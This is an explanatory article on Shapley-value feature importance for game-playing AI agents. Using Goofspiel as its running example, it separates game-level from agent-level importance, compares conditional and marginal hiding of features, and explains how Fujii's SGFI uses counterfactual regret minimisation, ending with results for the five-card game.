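# Global and Local Explanations of Game-Playing AI Agents: Measuring Which Features Matter in a Game and Which Ones an Agent Uses

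## What "global" and "local" mean for a game-playing agent

An explanation of a game-playing AI agent describes, in terms a person can follow, how the agent chooses its moves. Much of the research on such explanations uses features, which are named parts of what a player can observe, such as the card on the table, the cards left in the deck or the score. Researchers give each feature a number for how much it matters, and the meaning of that number depends on the question they are asking.

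Someone who has just lost to a program at Goofspiel, a bidding game with cards, could ask which information good play needs, or which information the program used when it held back its highest card. The answers may differ, because a program can ignore information that would have won it points and react to information that has no bearing on the outcome.

Fujii (2023), in *Quantifying Feature Importance of Games and Strategies via Shapley Values*, proposed a separate measure for each question. Fujii describes the first as a "global interpretation of the game itself" and the second as an account of the "local strategies" of individual AIs. "Global" and "local" already had other meanings in explainable AI research, and readers who assume the wrong meaning will misread a table of results. Distinguishing the meanings requires a little game theory and one formula.

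### Goofspiel and its four features

In Fujii's version, two players each hold *k* cards numbered 1 to *k*, and a third set of the same *k* cards forms a shuffled draw pile. In each round, one card from the pile goes face up in the centre. Both players then choose a card from their hands and show it at the same time. The player with the higher card scores the number on the centre card, and neither player scores if they tie. All three cards leave the game. After *k* rounds, the player with more points wins.

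Players give up the card they bid whether or not they win, which makes the game hard. Rhoads and Bartholdi (2012), in *The Game of Pure Strategy is solved!*, give the example of a player who bids the ace, the lowest of thirteen cards, on a king worth 13 points. If the opponent bid her own king to win it, the first player has twelve more points of bidding strength than she does for the rest of the game and should be content. If she bid a two, she won the 13 points and gave up only her second-lowest card.

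Fujii describes each situation in the game by four features:

- Center: the card now in the centre.
- Deck: the set of cards still in the draw pile.
- Opponent: the set of cards still in the opponent's hand.
- Point: the player's score minus the opponent's.

The player's own hand is not on the list because it determines which bids are legal, so Fujii treats it as always visible. Suppose one round of a four-card game has been played. The player holds 1, 2 and 4, Center is 3, Deck is {1, 4}, Opponent is {1, 2, 3} and Point is −2. We can infer from these values that the centre card in the first round was the 2, the player bid 3, and the opponent bid 4 and took the two points.

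The choice of features goes back to Fujii's *Evaluation of Feature Importance in Game States* (2021), a forerunner of the later paper. Fujii argues that people decide by picking out a few features of a position and guessing a good move from them, much as they recognise a pattern. For example, a player who is far behind gambles, and a player who is well ahead plays safe. The four features and the hand also include everything that matters for the rest of the game, so two situations that agree on all of them are equivalent from that point on, even if their histories differ.

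### Strategy, return and equilibrium

A strategy, which many papers call a policy, is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. "Always bid the card that equals the centre card" is a convenient example because the matching card is always still in hand. This strategy puts probability 1 on a single bid. Other strategies spread the probability over several cards.

The situations in that definition are information sets. An information set contains all the positions a player cannot tell apart, so the player must act the same way in each of them. Goofspiel hides very little, since every bid is eventually revealed, but it does hide the opponent's current bid. If the opponent holds 1, 2 and 3, the game could be in any of three positions, and the player must choose a bid with the same probabilities in all three. Information sets grow when the rules hide more. *Value Functions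 for Depth-Limited Solving in Zero-Sum Imperfect-Information Games* (2019) describes a variant in which players learn who won a bid but never see the opponent's card. A player who opens with a 3 in the five-card game and loses cannot know whether the opponent played the 4 or the 5.

The expected return is the average payoff a player gets when given strategies meet. In Fujii's notation it is

$$u_i(\sigma)=\sum_{h\in Z}\pi^{\sigma}(h)\,u_i(h),$$

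where σ stands for the strategies of both players, *Z* is the set of all ways the game can end, π is the probability of each ending under those strategies, and the last term is player *i*'s payoff there. Suppose the payoff is the difference in points. In the five-card game the copying strategy then has an expected return of 4 against an opponent who bids at random. Against an opponent who has figured it out, the return is −5. That opponent bids one higher than the centre card every time and throws away the 1 when the 5 comes up, so she collects 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10 points and gives up 5. Rhoads and Bartholdi make the point for the full game of thirteen cards: a player who can work out the opponent's next card wins every round but one, so no strategy without some randomness is safe.

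A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only their own. Rhoads and Bartholdi computed one for Goofspiel by working upwards from small games. Let *f*(*V*, *Y*, *P*) be the value to the first player when the hands are *V* and *Y* and the prize cards are *P*. Once the prize card *P<sub>k</sub>* is face up, bidding *V<sub>i</sub>* against *Y<sub>j</sub>* is worth

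$$X_{ij}=P_k\,\mathrm{sign}(V_i-Y_j)+f\bigl(V\setminus\{V_i\},\,Y\setminus\{Y_j\},\,P\setminus\{P_k\}\bigr),$$

that is, the points won or lost now plus the value of the game that remains. If the values of all the smaller games are already in storage, the table of *X* values is an ordinary one-move game, and linear programming finds the probabilities that guarantee the most. In the five-card game, with the 5 up in the first round, the equilibrium bid is the 5 about 86% of the time, the 1 about 11% and the 2 about 2%, and never the 3 or the 4. With the 3 up it is usually the 4. Since the two players start with equal hands and the same information, the equilibrium return is 0 for both.

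Exploitability measures how far a strategy falls short of this. Fujii defines it as the most an opponent can get against the strategy, minus what that opponent would get in equilibrium. For the copying strategy with five cards, this is 5 − 0 = 5 points. An equilibrium strategy has an exploitability of 0. Exploitability doesn't measure how well a strategy does against weak opponents, and the copying strategy does well against some of them.

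All of this depends on what counts as the payoff. Rhoads and Bartholdi maximise the expected margin in points, and warn that a player who only wants to win should sometimes play differently. Suppose the queen (12 points) and the king (13) are left, the first player holds 2 and 4, and the second holds ace and 3. Playing the 4 on the king guarantees that the first player wins the two rounds by at least one point. The strategy with the best average margin plays the 4 on the king only 52% of the time. It wins by an average of 12.52 points, but sometimes loses the two rounds by a point.

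The choice of payoff also determines which features can matter. The rule above computes a position's value from the two hands and the remaining prizes, not the score so far. A player who maximises the margin therefore doesn't need Point when all the cards are visible, though it could still give clues about cards when some are hidden. A player who only cares about winning does need Point. Under Fujii's rules, the player with more points wins, but Fujii does not state the scale of the returns in the 2023 experiments, so it is somewhat unclear how much difference a given amount of importance makes in play.

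### The Shapley value

The features of a position work together, so knowing the opponent's cards may be of little use without also knowing what the bidding is for. Any method that gives each feature its own number has to divide this joint effect among the features. Fujii, like many others, does this with the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide what a group of players achieves together.

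The input is a characteristic function *v*, which gives the amount that each subset of the players, or coalition, achieves without the others. If *F* is the set of all players, the Shapley value of player *i* is

$$\phi_i(v)=\sum_{C\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|C|!\,(|F|-|C|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl(v(C\cup\{i\})-v(C)\bigr).$$

The final bracket is what *i* adds by joining coalition *C*. The fraction is the share of all possible joining orders in which exactly the members of *C* come before *i*. So the Shapley value is the average amount a player adds over all possible joining orders.

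Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, illustrate the Shapley value with a parliament of 100 members. Parties A and B have 49 seats each and party C has 2. A vote needs a simple majority, so *v* is 1 for a coalition that can pass it and 0 otherwise. No party can pass a vote alone, but any two can, since even 49 and 2 make 51. Whatever order the parties join in, the second turns a losing coalition into a winning one and the other two add nothing. Each party comes second in two of the six possible orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3, and C has as much power over the result as A or B despite having only 2 seats.

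Four axioms describe what makes this division fair:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the difference between what all the players achieve together and what the empty coalition achieves.
- Linearity: if a new game is a weighted sum of two others, each player's share in it is the same weighted sum of that player's shares in the two.
- Symmetry: two players who would add the same amount to every coalition get the same share.
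- Nullity: a player who adds nothing to any coalition gets nothing.

Shapley proved that only one division satisfies all four axioms. Nullity does not follow from the other three, although Beechey and colleagues mistakenly say it does. Dividing the total equally among all players satisfies efficiency, linearity and symmetry, but it rewards players who contribute nothing. Nullity matters for feature importance because it prevents irrelevant features from receiving credit.

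To apply the formula to a game like Goofspiel, features take the place of the players, and *v*(*S*) becomes the result achieved when only the features in *S* are visible. In the smallest version of Goofspiel, each player has two cards and only the first bid involves a choice. A player who bids the 2 against a 1 takes the first prize and loses the second, so they win by a point if the first prize is 2 and lose by a point if it is 1. The correct first bid therefore matches the centre card. If the opponent sees everything and plays correctly, a player who sees the centre card can do the same and tie, for a return of 0. A player who sees none of the four features guesses wrong half the time and loses by a point each time, for an average return of −1/2. Seeing the deck is as good as seeing the centre card, because the deck holds the prize that is not in the centre.

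So whichever of Center and Deck becomes visible first adds 1/2, and the other adds nothing. Each comes first in half of the orders, so each gets 1/4. Opponent and Point are the same in every opening position, so they get 0. The shares add up to 1/2, the whole distance from −1/2 to 0, as efficiency requires. Hiding one feature at a time while leaving the rest visible would have given every feature a zero, because Center and Deck can each replace the other.

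In this example, *v* was the best return available to a player with limited sight, but it could equally have been the probability that a particular program bids its 2. The Shapley formula and axioms apply to both, so the question a Shapley value answers depends on the choice of characteristic function.

### Three meanings of "global" and "local"

In explainable AI generally, a global explanation usually covers a whole model, while a local one covers a single output. *Methods Overview*, a chapter in an online textbook on interpretable machine learning, describes local methods as those that explain individual predictions and global methods as those that describe how features affect predictions on average. For example, a Shapley value for one loan applicant's score would be local, and a ranking of features over the whole dataset would be global. One can easily move between the two by averaging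 local values over many cases to get a global figure, or by applying a global method to part of the data.

An agent makes a long series of choices, each of which changes the situation it faces next, so researchers who study agents trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) have adapted the words "global" and "local". *Local and global explanations of agent behavior* (Huber, Weitz and colleagues, 2021) uses "global" for explanations of the agent's overall strategy, meaning the actions it takes in different regions of the game, and "local" for explanations of a specific decision. Its global method shows people selected scenes of play, and its local method is a saliency map, which marks the parts of the screen on which a decision depended. The researchers combined the two in a user study because a saliency map for one moment doesn't show how the agent behaves elsewhere,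 while a set of scenes shows what the agent does but not which information it used. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) keeps the same division but replaces the saliency maps with another local method.

This usage is common but not fixed. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) reviewed more than 250 papers and found no consensus on how to classify them. It sorts methods by whether they explain the whole strategy, a particular sequence of interactions, or a single action. Explanations of a sequence are neither clearly global nor clearly local, but players often want them, for example when an agent gives up three low-value prizes in a row to keep its high cards.

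Fujii instead uses "global" to refer to the game and "local" to refer to one AI that plays it. The global measure compares how well a player can do with and without a feature, and it doesn't depend on any particular agent. The textbook chapter makes a similar distinction between insight into a model and insight into the data. It cautions that drawing conclusions about the world from a model requires an argument that the model reflects the world.

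The meanings cross, as three statements about Goofspiel show:

| Statement | Model or prediction | Whole strategy or one decision | Game or agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The centre card is why this agent bid its 2 here. | local | local | local |
| Over all positions, this agent's bids depend most on the centre card. | global | global | local |
| No player can bid well without seeing the centre card. | does not apply | does not apply | global |

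The two usages conflict in the middle row. Huber and colleagues treat a claim about everything an agent does as the most global kind of explanation, but Fujii treats it as local, because another agent might play the same game differently. A ranking of features that is "global" in the reinforcement learning sense therefore does not by itself show which features matter in the game. Fujii's two terms also include no separate name for a fourth kind of statement, about what good play requires in one particular position, such as the endgame with the queen and king above.

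Fujii suggests that explaining strategies close enough to optimal characterises "the essence of the game itself". This seems partly right, since a strategy that nobody can exploit cannot have missed much that matters. But Fujii notes in an earlier paper that a game can have more than one equilibrium. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, all equilibria give a player the same return, but their strategies may bid differently in the same position and respond to different features. A measure based on the best attainable return therefore gives one answer for the game, while a measure based on a strong agent's bids may give different answers for equally strong agents. The same problem arises with predictive models in statistics, where several models can perform similarly but lead to different interpretations.

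Two plainer terms avoid the clash. Game-level importance is how much seeing a feature raises the return a player can get with the best available strategy. Agent-level importance is how much a feature changes what one given agent does, earns or predicts. Beechey and colleagues insist on keeping these three effects separate. An agent-level figure can cover a single decision or the whole strategy, so anyone reporting one has to specify which. Fujii's Shapley Game Feature Importance (SGFI) measures game-level importance, and the companion Shapley Strategy Feature Importance (SSFI) measures agent-level importance for one decision.

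In the two-card game, game-level and agent-level importance can differ widely. Center and Deck each have a game-level importance of 1/4. But if an agent always opens with its 2, its bids don't depend on the cards, so all four features have an agent-level importance of zero for those bids. On average, this agent loses half a point per game to an opponent who looks at the table.

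## Choosing features and deciding how to hide them

Before computing feature importance, a researcher has to decide which features to list and what to substitute for a feature hidden from the player. Both decisions change the importance scores, and the second can move all the credit from one feature to another even when the agent's moves stay the same.

### Choosing the features

A feature is worth listing only if people would learn something from knowing its importance. Fujii's four features are things that Goofspiel players talk about. Splitting Deck and Opponent into one yes-or-no feature per card would give a finer list. In the five-card game, this would raise the number of features from four to twelve and the number of subsets from 16 to 4,096, and few players would care how much it matters that the 2 is still in the pile. In board games, the squares are an obvious choice. Beechey and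 colleagues use the 16 squares of a small Minesweeper grid, on which the player opens squares and works out from the numbers where the mines are. With squares as features, a pattern that covers several squares has no importance score of its own, and its credit is spread over those squares.

Features that determine the legal moves have to stay visible. If a player can't tell whether her hand is {1, 2} or {3, 5} and follows one rule for both, she will sometimes bid a card she doesn't hold. Fujii avoids this by merging only information sets with the same legal moves, which in Goofspiel means the same hand. Beechey and colleagues average over all situations. This can give an unavailable move some probability, so they set that probability to zero and rescale the rest. Fujii's solution is cleaner, but it gives the hand no importance, even though the hand shows how many rounds remain and which cards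 the player has spent.

Features also shouldn't repeat one another, because duplicates share credit. Suppose someone lists the centre card twice in the two-card game from the previous section, once as a number and once as a picture. Three features now reveal the first prize: Deck and the two entries for the centre card. Whichever becomes visible first adds the whole 1/2, so each gets 1/6. The centre card's total rises from 1/4 to 1/3 and Deck's value falls from 1/4 to 1/6, although the game hasn't changed. *MinShap* (2026) describes the general problem that a feature can still have a positive Shapley value when it adds nothing once all the others are visible, because it adds something when some of them are missing.

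Fujii ran into this with Point. In the position described earlier, where the player holds 1, 2 and 4, the hand and the other three features imply that she is two points behind, so Fujii left Point out of the calculation. In a second position from the same four-card game, the player holds 1 and 4, Center is 3, Deck is {4}, Opponent is {3, 4} and Point is +3. She has spent her 2 and 3, the opponent has spent the 1 and 2, and the prizes were 1 and 2. From the other features alone, her lead could be 1, 2 or 3, because she may have won both rounds, or tied one and won the other. Point adds information here, and Fujii kept it. The two sets of results therefore can't be compared feature by feature, because in the first position any effect of the score on the bid counts towards the features that imply the score.

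Dropping a feature only works if it exactly duplicates another. Center and Deck always overlap, since the card on the table can't also be in the pile, but after the first round of a longer game neither usually determines the other. Dropping one then loses information, while keeping both requires deciding what the visible one reveals about the hidden one.

### Two cars that turn the same way

Beechey and colleagues show how much depends on this with a self-driving car that follows road signs. The sign at the first junction has an arrow pointing right and a distance of 10 miles, and the car turns right. Its two features are direction and distance. A Shapley value requires the probability of turning right when part of the sign is hidden, and the car's ordinary driving doesn't settle what that is. They consider two agents:

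| Probability of turning right | Both visible | Direction only | Distance only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Agent B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

Agent A follows the arrow and guesses if it can't see one. Agent B turns right if it sees either a right arrow or a distance of 10 miles.

The features can become visible in two orders. For Agent A, direction raises the probability from 0.5 to 1 whether it comes first or second, so its Shapley value is ½(0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5, and distance gets 0. For Agent B, whichever feature comes first adds 0.5 and the other adds nothing, so each gets 0.25. When the whole sign is visible, the two cars behave identically, so watching them drive would not reveal which explanation belongs to which car.

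### Ways to hide a feature

One way to fill in the table is to take features away and solve the game again, or train a new agent, for each subset. Beechey and colleagues reject this as an explanation of an existing agent. Training may never settle on a strategy when the agent sees only part of the situation. Even if it does, they argue, the new agent has solved a different optimisation problem, so it may not behave as the original would have, particularly if the original played badly or didn't learn from rewards at all. The agent that always opens with its 2 is an extreme case, because retraining it with nothing hidden turns it into a player that matches the centre card. Comparing retrained versions would therefore credit Center for opening bids, even though the original agent's opening bids never depended on it.

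Game-level importance compares the best strategies available with and without a feature, so the player must be free to adapt. If she can't see Center, she should work out the prize from Deck when that is possible. If she kept her old strategy, the measure would mix the points she lost because information was missing with those she lost because she failed to adjust. Fujii therefore solves the game again for every subset of features to measure game-level importance. This assumes that the solver gets about equally close to the best strategy each time, since a poor solution for one subset would look like a difference in importance.

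Conditional hiding leaves the agent alone and averages what it does over the situations that agree with the visible features. Let *s* be the situation to explain, *C* the set of visible features, *s<sub>C</sub>* their values, and σ(*a* | *s*) the probability that the agent takes action *a* in *s*. Then

$$v_{\text{cond}}(C)=\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s_C)\,\sigma(a\mid s'),$$

where *p*(*s*′ | *s<sub>C</sub>*) is how often the agent, following its own strategy, is in *s*′ among all the times it meets those visible values. Beechey and colleagues prove that no other rule restricted to the visible features comes closer to the agent's actual probabilities, if we measure closeness by average squared error. It also works for any agent, good or bad.

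Conditional hiding is difficult because it requires knowing which feature values occur together. In a small game a program can count how often they do, but large games require an estimate. In *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, Beechey and Şimşek (2025) blank out random sets of features and train a second network to predict the original agent's action probabilities from the rest. Different situations look the same once some features are blank, so the network can't get every case right. The prediction with the smallest squared error is the average over those situations, which is the sum above. *ReShap* (2026), a method for turning a trained strategy into a more readable one, also uses conditional hiding.

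Marginal hiding keeps the visible values and fills in the hidden ones from a randomly drawn situation, whether or not the two fit together:

$$v_{\text{marg}}(C)=\sum_{s'}p(s')\,\sigma(a\mid s_C,\,s'_{\bar C}),$$

where *C̄* is the set of hidden features. It assumes in effect that the visible and hidden features are independent. If they are, both formulas give the same answer.

On the car's route, direction and distance are not independent. The car passes a sign with a right arrow and 10 miles, then one with a left arrow and 2 miles, and makes half its decisions at each. Either feature alone identifies the sign, so conditional hiding gives direction and distance 0.25 each, as for Agent B. It gives the same result for any car that makes these two turns, even one whose program reads only the arrow. Marginal hiding would give that program Agent A's values, 0.5 for direction and 0 for distance,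 but it would do so by showing the car a left arrow with 10 miles, a sign that is not on its route.

Goofspiel produces many such combinations. In Fujii's position with 1, 2 and 4 in hand and the 3 in the centre, we could hide Deck by replacing it with the deck from another second-round position with the same hand. If all those positions are equally likely, half of the draws put a second 3 in the pile. A strategy stored as a table has no entry for such a position. Fujii's measure for individual agents also draws hidden values from random information sets with the same hand. When the resulting combination doesn't exist, it uses the agent's average bid for that hand. The calculation can then continue, but its result partly reflects how often the average bid was needed.

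A simpler method is to feed the agent a fixed value, such as zero or the average, in place of the hidden feature. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, describe this method as efficient but very sensitive to the value chosen. Beechey and colleagues object that an agent has no reason to treat the value as meaning "unknown". In Goofspiel, for example, a Point of 0 means that the scores are level, so an agent that plays differently when level will also do so when 0 replaces the hidden Point. A value that never occurs in the game avoids this confusion, but the agent's response to it may be arbitrary. Beechey and Şimşek use such a value only as input to their second network, which has learned that it marks a hidden feature.

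The agent can learn this too, if its designers hide features at random throughout training, as one group did with the colours of pieces in Connect Four. Anyone can then observe how the agent actually behaves when information is missing. However, the method can't explain an agent already trained in the usual way, and training becomes unstable if too much is hidden. Earlier work limited the number of hidden features to avoid this instability. Beechey and colleagues criticise that limit because some features only matter once others are hidden, as with Center and Deck in the two-card game.

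Removing an object changes the position itself, so it differs from hiding the object, even though the two can look alike. If a researcher takes a knight off a chessboard to see how the program's choice changes, the knight can no longer move or defend anything. If we take the 4 out of the opponent's hand in Goofspiel, she can no longer bid it. If we only hide her hand, she can still bid the 4, and the player has to allow for that. Removal can show how much an object matters to the position, but if the agent's move changes, we can't tell whether the cause was the loss of the object or the loss of information about it.

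### The dispute over conditional and marginal hiding

In the literature, conditional values are also called "observational" or "on-manifold", and marginal values are also called "interventional". There are good objections to both methods. Marginal hiding tests the agent in impossible situations, and conditional hiding gives credit to features that the agent doesn't use.

The copying strategy, which always bids the card equal to the centre card, shows the second problem. Suppose it holds 1, 2 and 4 and the 4 is in the centre, so it bids the 4. It has already spent the cards that match the earlier prizes, so its hand always consists of the centre card plus the cards in the deck. If only the hand is visible, the centre card is equally likely to be any of the three, and the probability of bidding the 4 is 1/3. If the deck {1, 2} is also visible, the centre card must be the 4. Conditional hiding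 therefore splits the remaining 2/3 equally, 1/3 to Center and 1/3 to Deck. Marginal hiding gives Center all 2/3 and Deck nothing, which matches how the program works.

Nullity doesn't rule out the credit for Deck. Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, points out that the axioms apply to the characteristic function rather than to the model. Deck adds nothing to the copier's program, but it does add something to the conditional average. Rozenfeld gives the size of the effect for a linear model with two features of mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ. If the model uses only the second feature, with weight β₂, the conditional value of the unused first feature is

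$$\phi_1=\frac{\rho}{2}\,\beta_2\,x_1.$$

With a correlation of 0.8, a weight of 1 and both features equal to 1, the unused feature gets 0.4 and the only feature used gets 0.6.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, proposed that the choice should depend on the application. They call marginal values true to the model because only inputs that the model uses get credit, and conditional values true to the data because they reflect which features carry information about the output. For example, they trained a linear model to predict mortality from four features of about 25,000 people, leaving out body mass index. Body mass index got no marginal credit but some conditional credit, because it correlates with the features that the model did use. Conditional values can therefore help reveal that a lender's model still relies on a sensitive feature through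 other features, even after the lender has removed it.

They tested each approach where they expected it to do well. To test how well the marginal approach explains a model, they used a loan dataset and ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value. They then set up to ten features to their averages, one at a time, and recorded how far the predicted risk of default fell. The predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking. This evidence is weaker than it seems. The test changes a feature without changing the ones correlated with it, as marginal hiding does, so the marginal ranking was almost certain to do better in a linear model.

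To illustrate the case for being true to the data, Chen and colleagues simulated a drug response that depended on 40 out of 1,000 genes and fitted a model that tends to pick one gene from each correlated group. Conditional values recovered more of the 40 genes than marginal values did. But when they switched to a model that spreads its weights over correlated genes, marginal values did about as well. Fitting that model took seconds, while the conditional calculation took six hours. They concluded that being true to the model is best for most uses of explainable AI.

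Later authors have been more willing to choose between marginal and conditional hiding. Rozenfeld argues that conditional hiding is unsound in principle. Marginal hiding corresponds to an intervention that sets some inputs and leaves the rest as they were. For two features, he shows that the conditional Shapley value equals the average of two causal calculations, one that assumes the first feature causes the second and one that assumes the reverse. Conditional hiding thus treats a correlation as causation in both directions. This argument is strong if explaining an output requires identifying what caused it, as Rozenfeld believes, but weaker if we only want to know which visible facts would let us predict the agent's bid.

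Jullum, Olsen and colleagues (2025) disagree in *shapr*, a paper on their software for conditional values. They say that marginal values are known to mislead when features depend strongly on one another, partly because the model's output for implausible inputs has little practical relevance. They also note that the 2017 paper that made Shapley explanations popular defines them with the conditional formula but recommends an estimation method that computes marginal values. Almost all of the available software also computes marginal values, so someone who reports "SHAP values", named after the most popular package, has probably used marginal hiding, whatever formula appears in the text.

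Rozenfeld accepted part of this criticism in a second paper, *On Model Extrapolation in Marginal Shapley Values* (2024). He takes a quantity that rises with *x*₁, more steeply once *x*₁ is positive, and adds a second feature that only records whether *x*₁ is positive. A linear model and a decision tree can both fit this perfectly on every input that can occur and still disagree about impossible combinations, such as a negative *x*₁ labelled as positive. If the slopes are 1 and 2, Rozenfeld's formulas at *x*₁ = −2 give the second feature a marginal Shapley value of about +0.30 in the linear model and −0.90 in the tree.

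He proposes computing values separately within regions where the features fit together, then using causal knowledge to combine the results. This avoids the impossible inputs, but someone has to supply the causal knowledge, and the resulting values violate the symmetry axiom.

Two papers come closer to the view of Chen and colleagues. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) treats marginal and conditional values as answering different questions. Marginal values describe what happens if we force an input to change, while conditional values describe what we expect after observing it. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) recommends conditional values for finding out which features carry information about a prediction, and regards the marginal method's impossible inputs as a real drawback for that purpose.

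Whether the choice helps the people who read the explanations is less clear. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues compared eight versions of the Shapley value in 3,735 case reviews by 37 participants, some of them professional fraud analysts. No version reliably made their decisions more accurate, but conditional values raised the odds of reporting higher confidence to about 1.6 times those without an explanation. The cases concerned fraud and other risks, not games, but a player who studies an agent's bids could easily become more confident without becoming more accurate.

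Beechey and colleagues prefer conditional hiding for agents. They argue that a neural network usually uses all its inputs to some degree, so the guarantee that unused features score zero rarely matters in practice. They also argue that nobody can interpret an agent's response to a state that doesn't exist. They leave the decision to the user, as long as the user understands the assumptions. Their first argument seems weaker for programs with simple rules, such as the copier or the arrow-reading car, where the zero is the most informative number in the table.

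Unlike a fixed dataset, a game contains correlations that the agent's own play helps to create. The rules of Goofspiel guarantee that the centre card isn't in the deck, but we can work out what is in the deck from the copier's hand only because the copier has been copying since the first round. If we started it in the middle of a game with an arbitrary hand, it would bid by the same rule whenever it held the matching card, yet Deck could get a different conditional value. Conditional results therefore depend on which games went into the average, and researchers should report which games they used. Marginal results need a different check, which is easy in games because the rules determine exactly which combinations are impossible. A researcher can count how many of the test positions could never occur, then repeat the calculation with another way of handling them to see whether the ranking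 changes.

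## Measuring which features matter in the game itself

A Goofspiel player who can't see the centre card earns less on average than one who can. Game theorists call the difference the value of information. Fujii's SGFI measures how much a player can earn with each combination of the four features, then uses the Shapley formula to divide the total value of information among them.

### Solving the game for every set of visible features

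The calculation has five steps:

1. Choose a target player and list the features she could see.
2. For each subset *S* of the features, merge all of her information sets that have the same legal moves and the same values for the features in *S*. She now has to bid with the same probabilities in all the merged situations. Leave the opponent's information sets alone.
3. Find an approximate Nash equilibrium of the new game.
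4. Record the target player's expected return in that equilibrium as *v*(*S*).
5. Put the values *v*(*S*) into the Shapley formula.

Suppose only Center is visible in the five-card game, the target player holds 1, 4 and 5, and the 3 is in the centre. She has to bid the same way whether she is ahead or behind, and whether or not the opponent still has their 5.

A game in which a player can no longer tell some situations apart is an abstraction of the original game. Researchers usually build abstractions to make a large game, such as poker, small enough to solve, and they want to lose as little as possible. Fujii instead uses abstractions to measure this loss with SGFI.

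### Counterfactual regret minimisation

Finding the equilibrium takes almost all the computing time. Fujii uses a form of counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR). D'Orazio, Morrill and colleagues call CFR the dominant framework for approximating equilibria in sequential games with hidden information in *Alternative Function Approximation Parameterizations for Solving Games* (2019). In CFR, a program repeatedly plays both sides of the game. After each round, it calculates how much better each move would have done, called the move's regret, and makes moves with higher regret more likely.

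Lanctot, Gibson and colleagues (2012), in *No-Regret Learning in Extensive-Form Games with Imperfect Recall*, set out the calculation. The counterfactual value of an information set *I* for player *i* is

$$v_i(\sigma,I)=\sum_{z\in Z_I}\pi^{\sigma}_{-i}(z[I])\;\pi^{\sigma}(z[I],z)\;u_i(z).$$

Here *Z<sub>I</sub>* contains every ending the game can reach through *I*, and *z*[*I*] is the position in *I* on the way to the ending *z*. The first probability includes only the opponent's actions and the shuffle, as if player *i* had been trying to reach that position. The second is the probability of going from that position to *z*, and the last term is the payoff.

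The regret for an action *a* is the amount by which this value would rise if the player always chose *a* at *I*. The program adds up the regrets over all rounds so far into a total *R<sup>T</sup>*(*I*, *a*) and sets the next strategy to

$$\sigma^{T+1}(I,a)=\frac{R^{T,+}(I,a)}{\sum_{b}R^{T,+}(I,b)},$$

where the plus sign means that negative totals count as zero. If no total is positive, all actions get the same probability.

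The two-card game shows how this works and how merging affects it. Suppose the 2 is in the centre and both players begin by bidding at random. Bidding the 2 wins by a point if the opponent bids the 1 and ties otherwise, so its average return is 1/2. Bidding the 1 returns −1/2 on average, and the random strategy returns 0. The regrets are therefore proportional to +1/2 and −1/2, and in the next round the program always bids the 2. When the 1 is in the centre, the regrets are reversed. If we hide all four features, the two situations become one information set, so the program adds their regrets and gets zero for both bids. The target player keeps bidding at random while the opponent learns to match the centre card, and the target's return falls to −1/2.

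The strategy in any single round can keep swinging back and forth, so CFR returns the average over all rounds. In a two-player zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, this average approaches an equilibrium if neither player ever forgets anything. Lanctot and colleagues give a bound on a player's average regret after *T* rounds:

$$\text{average regret}\;\le\;\Delta\,N\,\sqrt{\frac{m}{T}},$$

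where Δ is the difference between the player's best and worst payoffs, *N* is the number of her information sets and *m* is the largest number of actions in any of them. Halving the bound therefore takes four times as many rounds, and a player with more information sets may need longer to learn. Fujii saves time with a sampled version, which tries every bid of the player whose strategy it is updating but draws the opponent's bids and the prizes at random.

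### Why an extra feature can't lower the return

In a zero-sum game, the opponent's best reply to a strategy is also the worst outcome for the player who uses it. In equilibrium, the target player therefore gets the most that she can guarantee herself. If Σ<sub>*i*</sub>(*S*) is the set of strategies available to her when she sees only the features in *S*, then

$$v(S)=\max_{\sigma_i\in\Sigma_i(S)}\;\min_{\sigma_{-i}}\;u_i(\sigma_i,\sigma_{-i}).$$

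We can also write this in terms of exploitability. Let *v<sub>i</sub>*\* be the target player's equilibrium return in the original game. The opponent's payoffs are the target's with the sign reversed, so the least that strategy σ<sub>*i*</sub> can earn is *v<sub>i</sub>*\* − ε<sub>*i*</sub>(σ<sub>*i*</sub>), where ε<sub>*i*</sub> is its exploitability. Substituting this into the formula above gives

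$$v(S)=v_i^*-\min_{\sigma_i\in\Sigma_i(S)}\varepsilon_i(\sigma_i).$$

The return with limited sight is thus the value of the full game minus the exploitability of the best strategy available with limited sight. In Goofspiel the value of the full game is 0, so *v*(*S*) is the negative of that exploitability.

A player who sees more features can always ignore the extra ones, so every strategy in Σ<sub>*i*</sub>(*S*) remains available when *S* grows, and the maximum can't fall. If the program has solved every game exactly, no feature makes a negative contribution, so no SGFI value can be negative. Fujii takes an equivalent theorem from earlier research on abstraction: in a two-player zero-sum game, the equilibrium strategy of a finer abstraction is never more exploitable than that of a coarser one.

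The theorem fails if the opponent's information sets are merged too. Suppose we hid all four features from the opponent in five-card Goofspiel. The order of her bids would be unrelated to the order of the prizes, so a target player who copied the centre card would win by 4 points on average whatever the opponent did. Copying would look like an excellent strategy, even though an opponent who sees all the features beats it by 5 points. Hiding the same features from both players would be even worse, because the game would remain symmetric. Each player's equilibrium return would be 0 for every subset, and SGFI would score every feature 0.

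### Results for five-card Goofspiel

Fujii solved all 16 abstractions of the five-card game with 10 million timesteps of learning for each, and obtained these values:

| Feature | SGFI | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Center | 0.298 | 38% |
| Deck | 0.295 | 37% |
| Opponent | 0.096 | 12% |
| Point | 0.101 | 13% |
| Total | 0.790 | 100% |

Fujii finds the order intuitive because the obvious way to play is to bid high for a valuable card and save high cards while valuable prizes remain in the pile.

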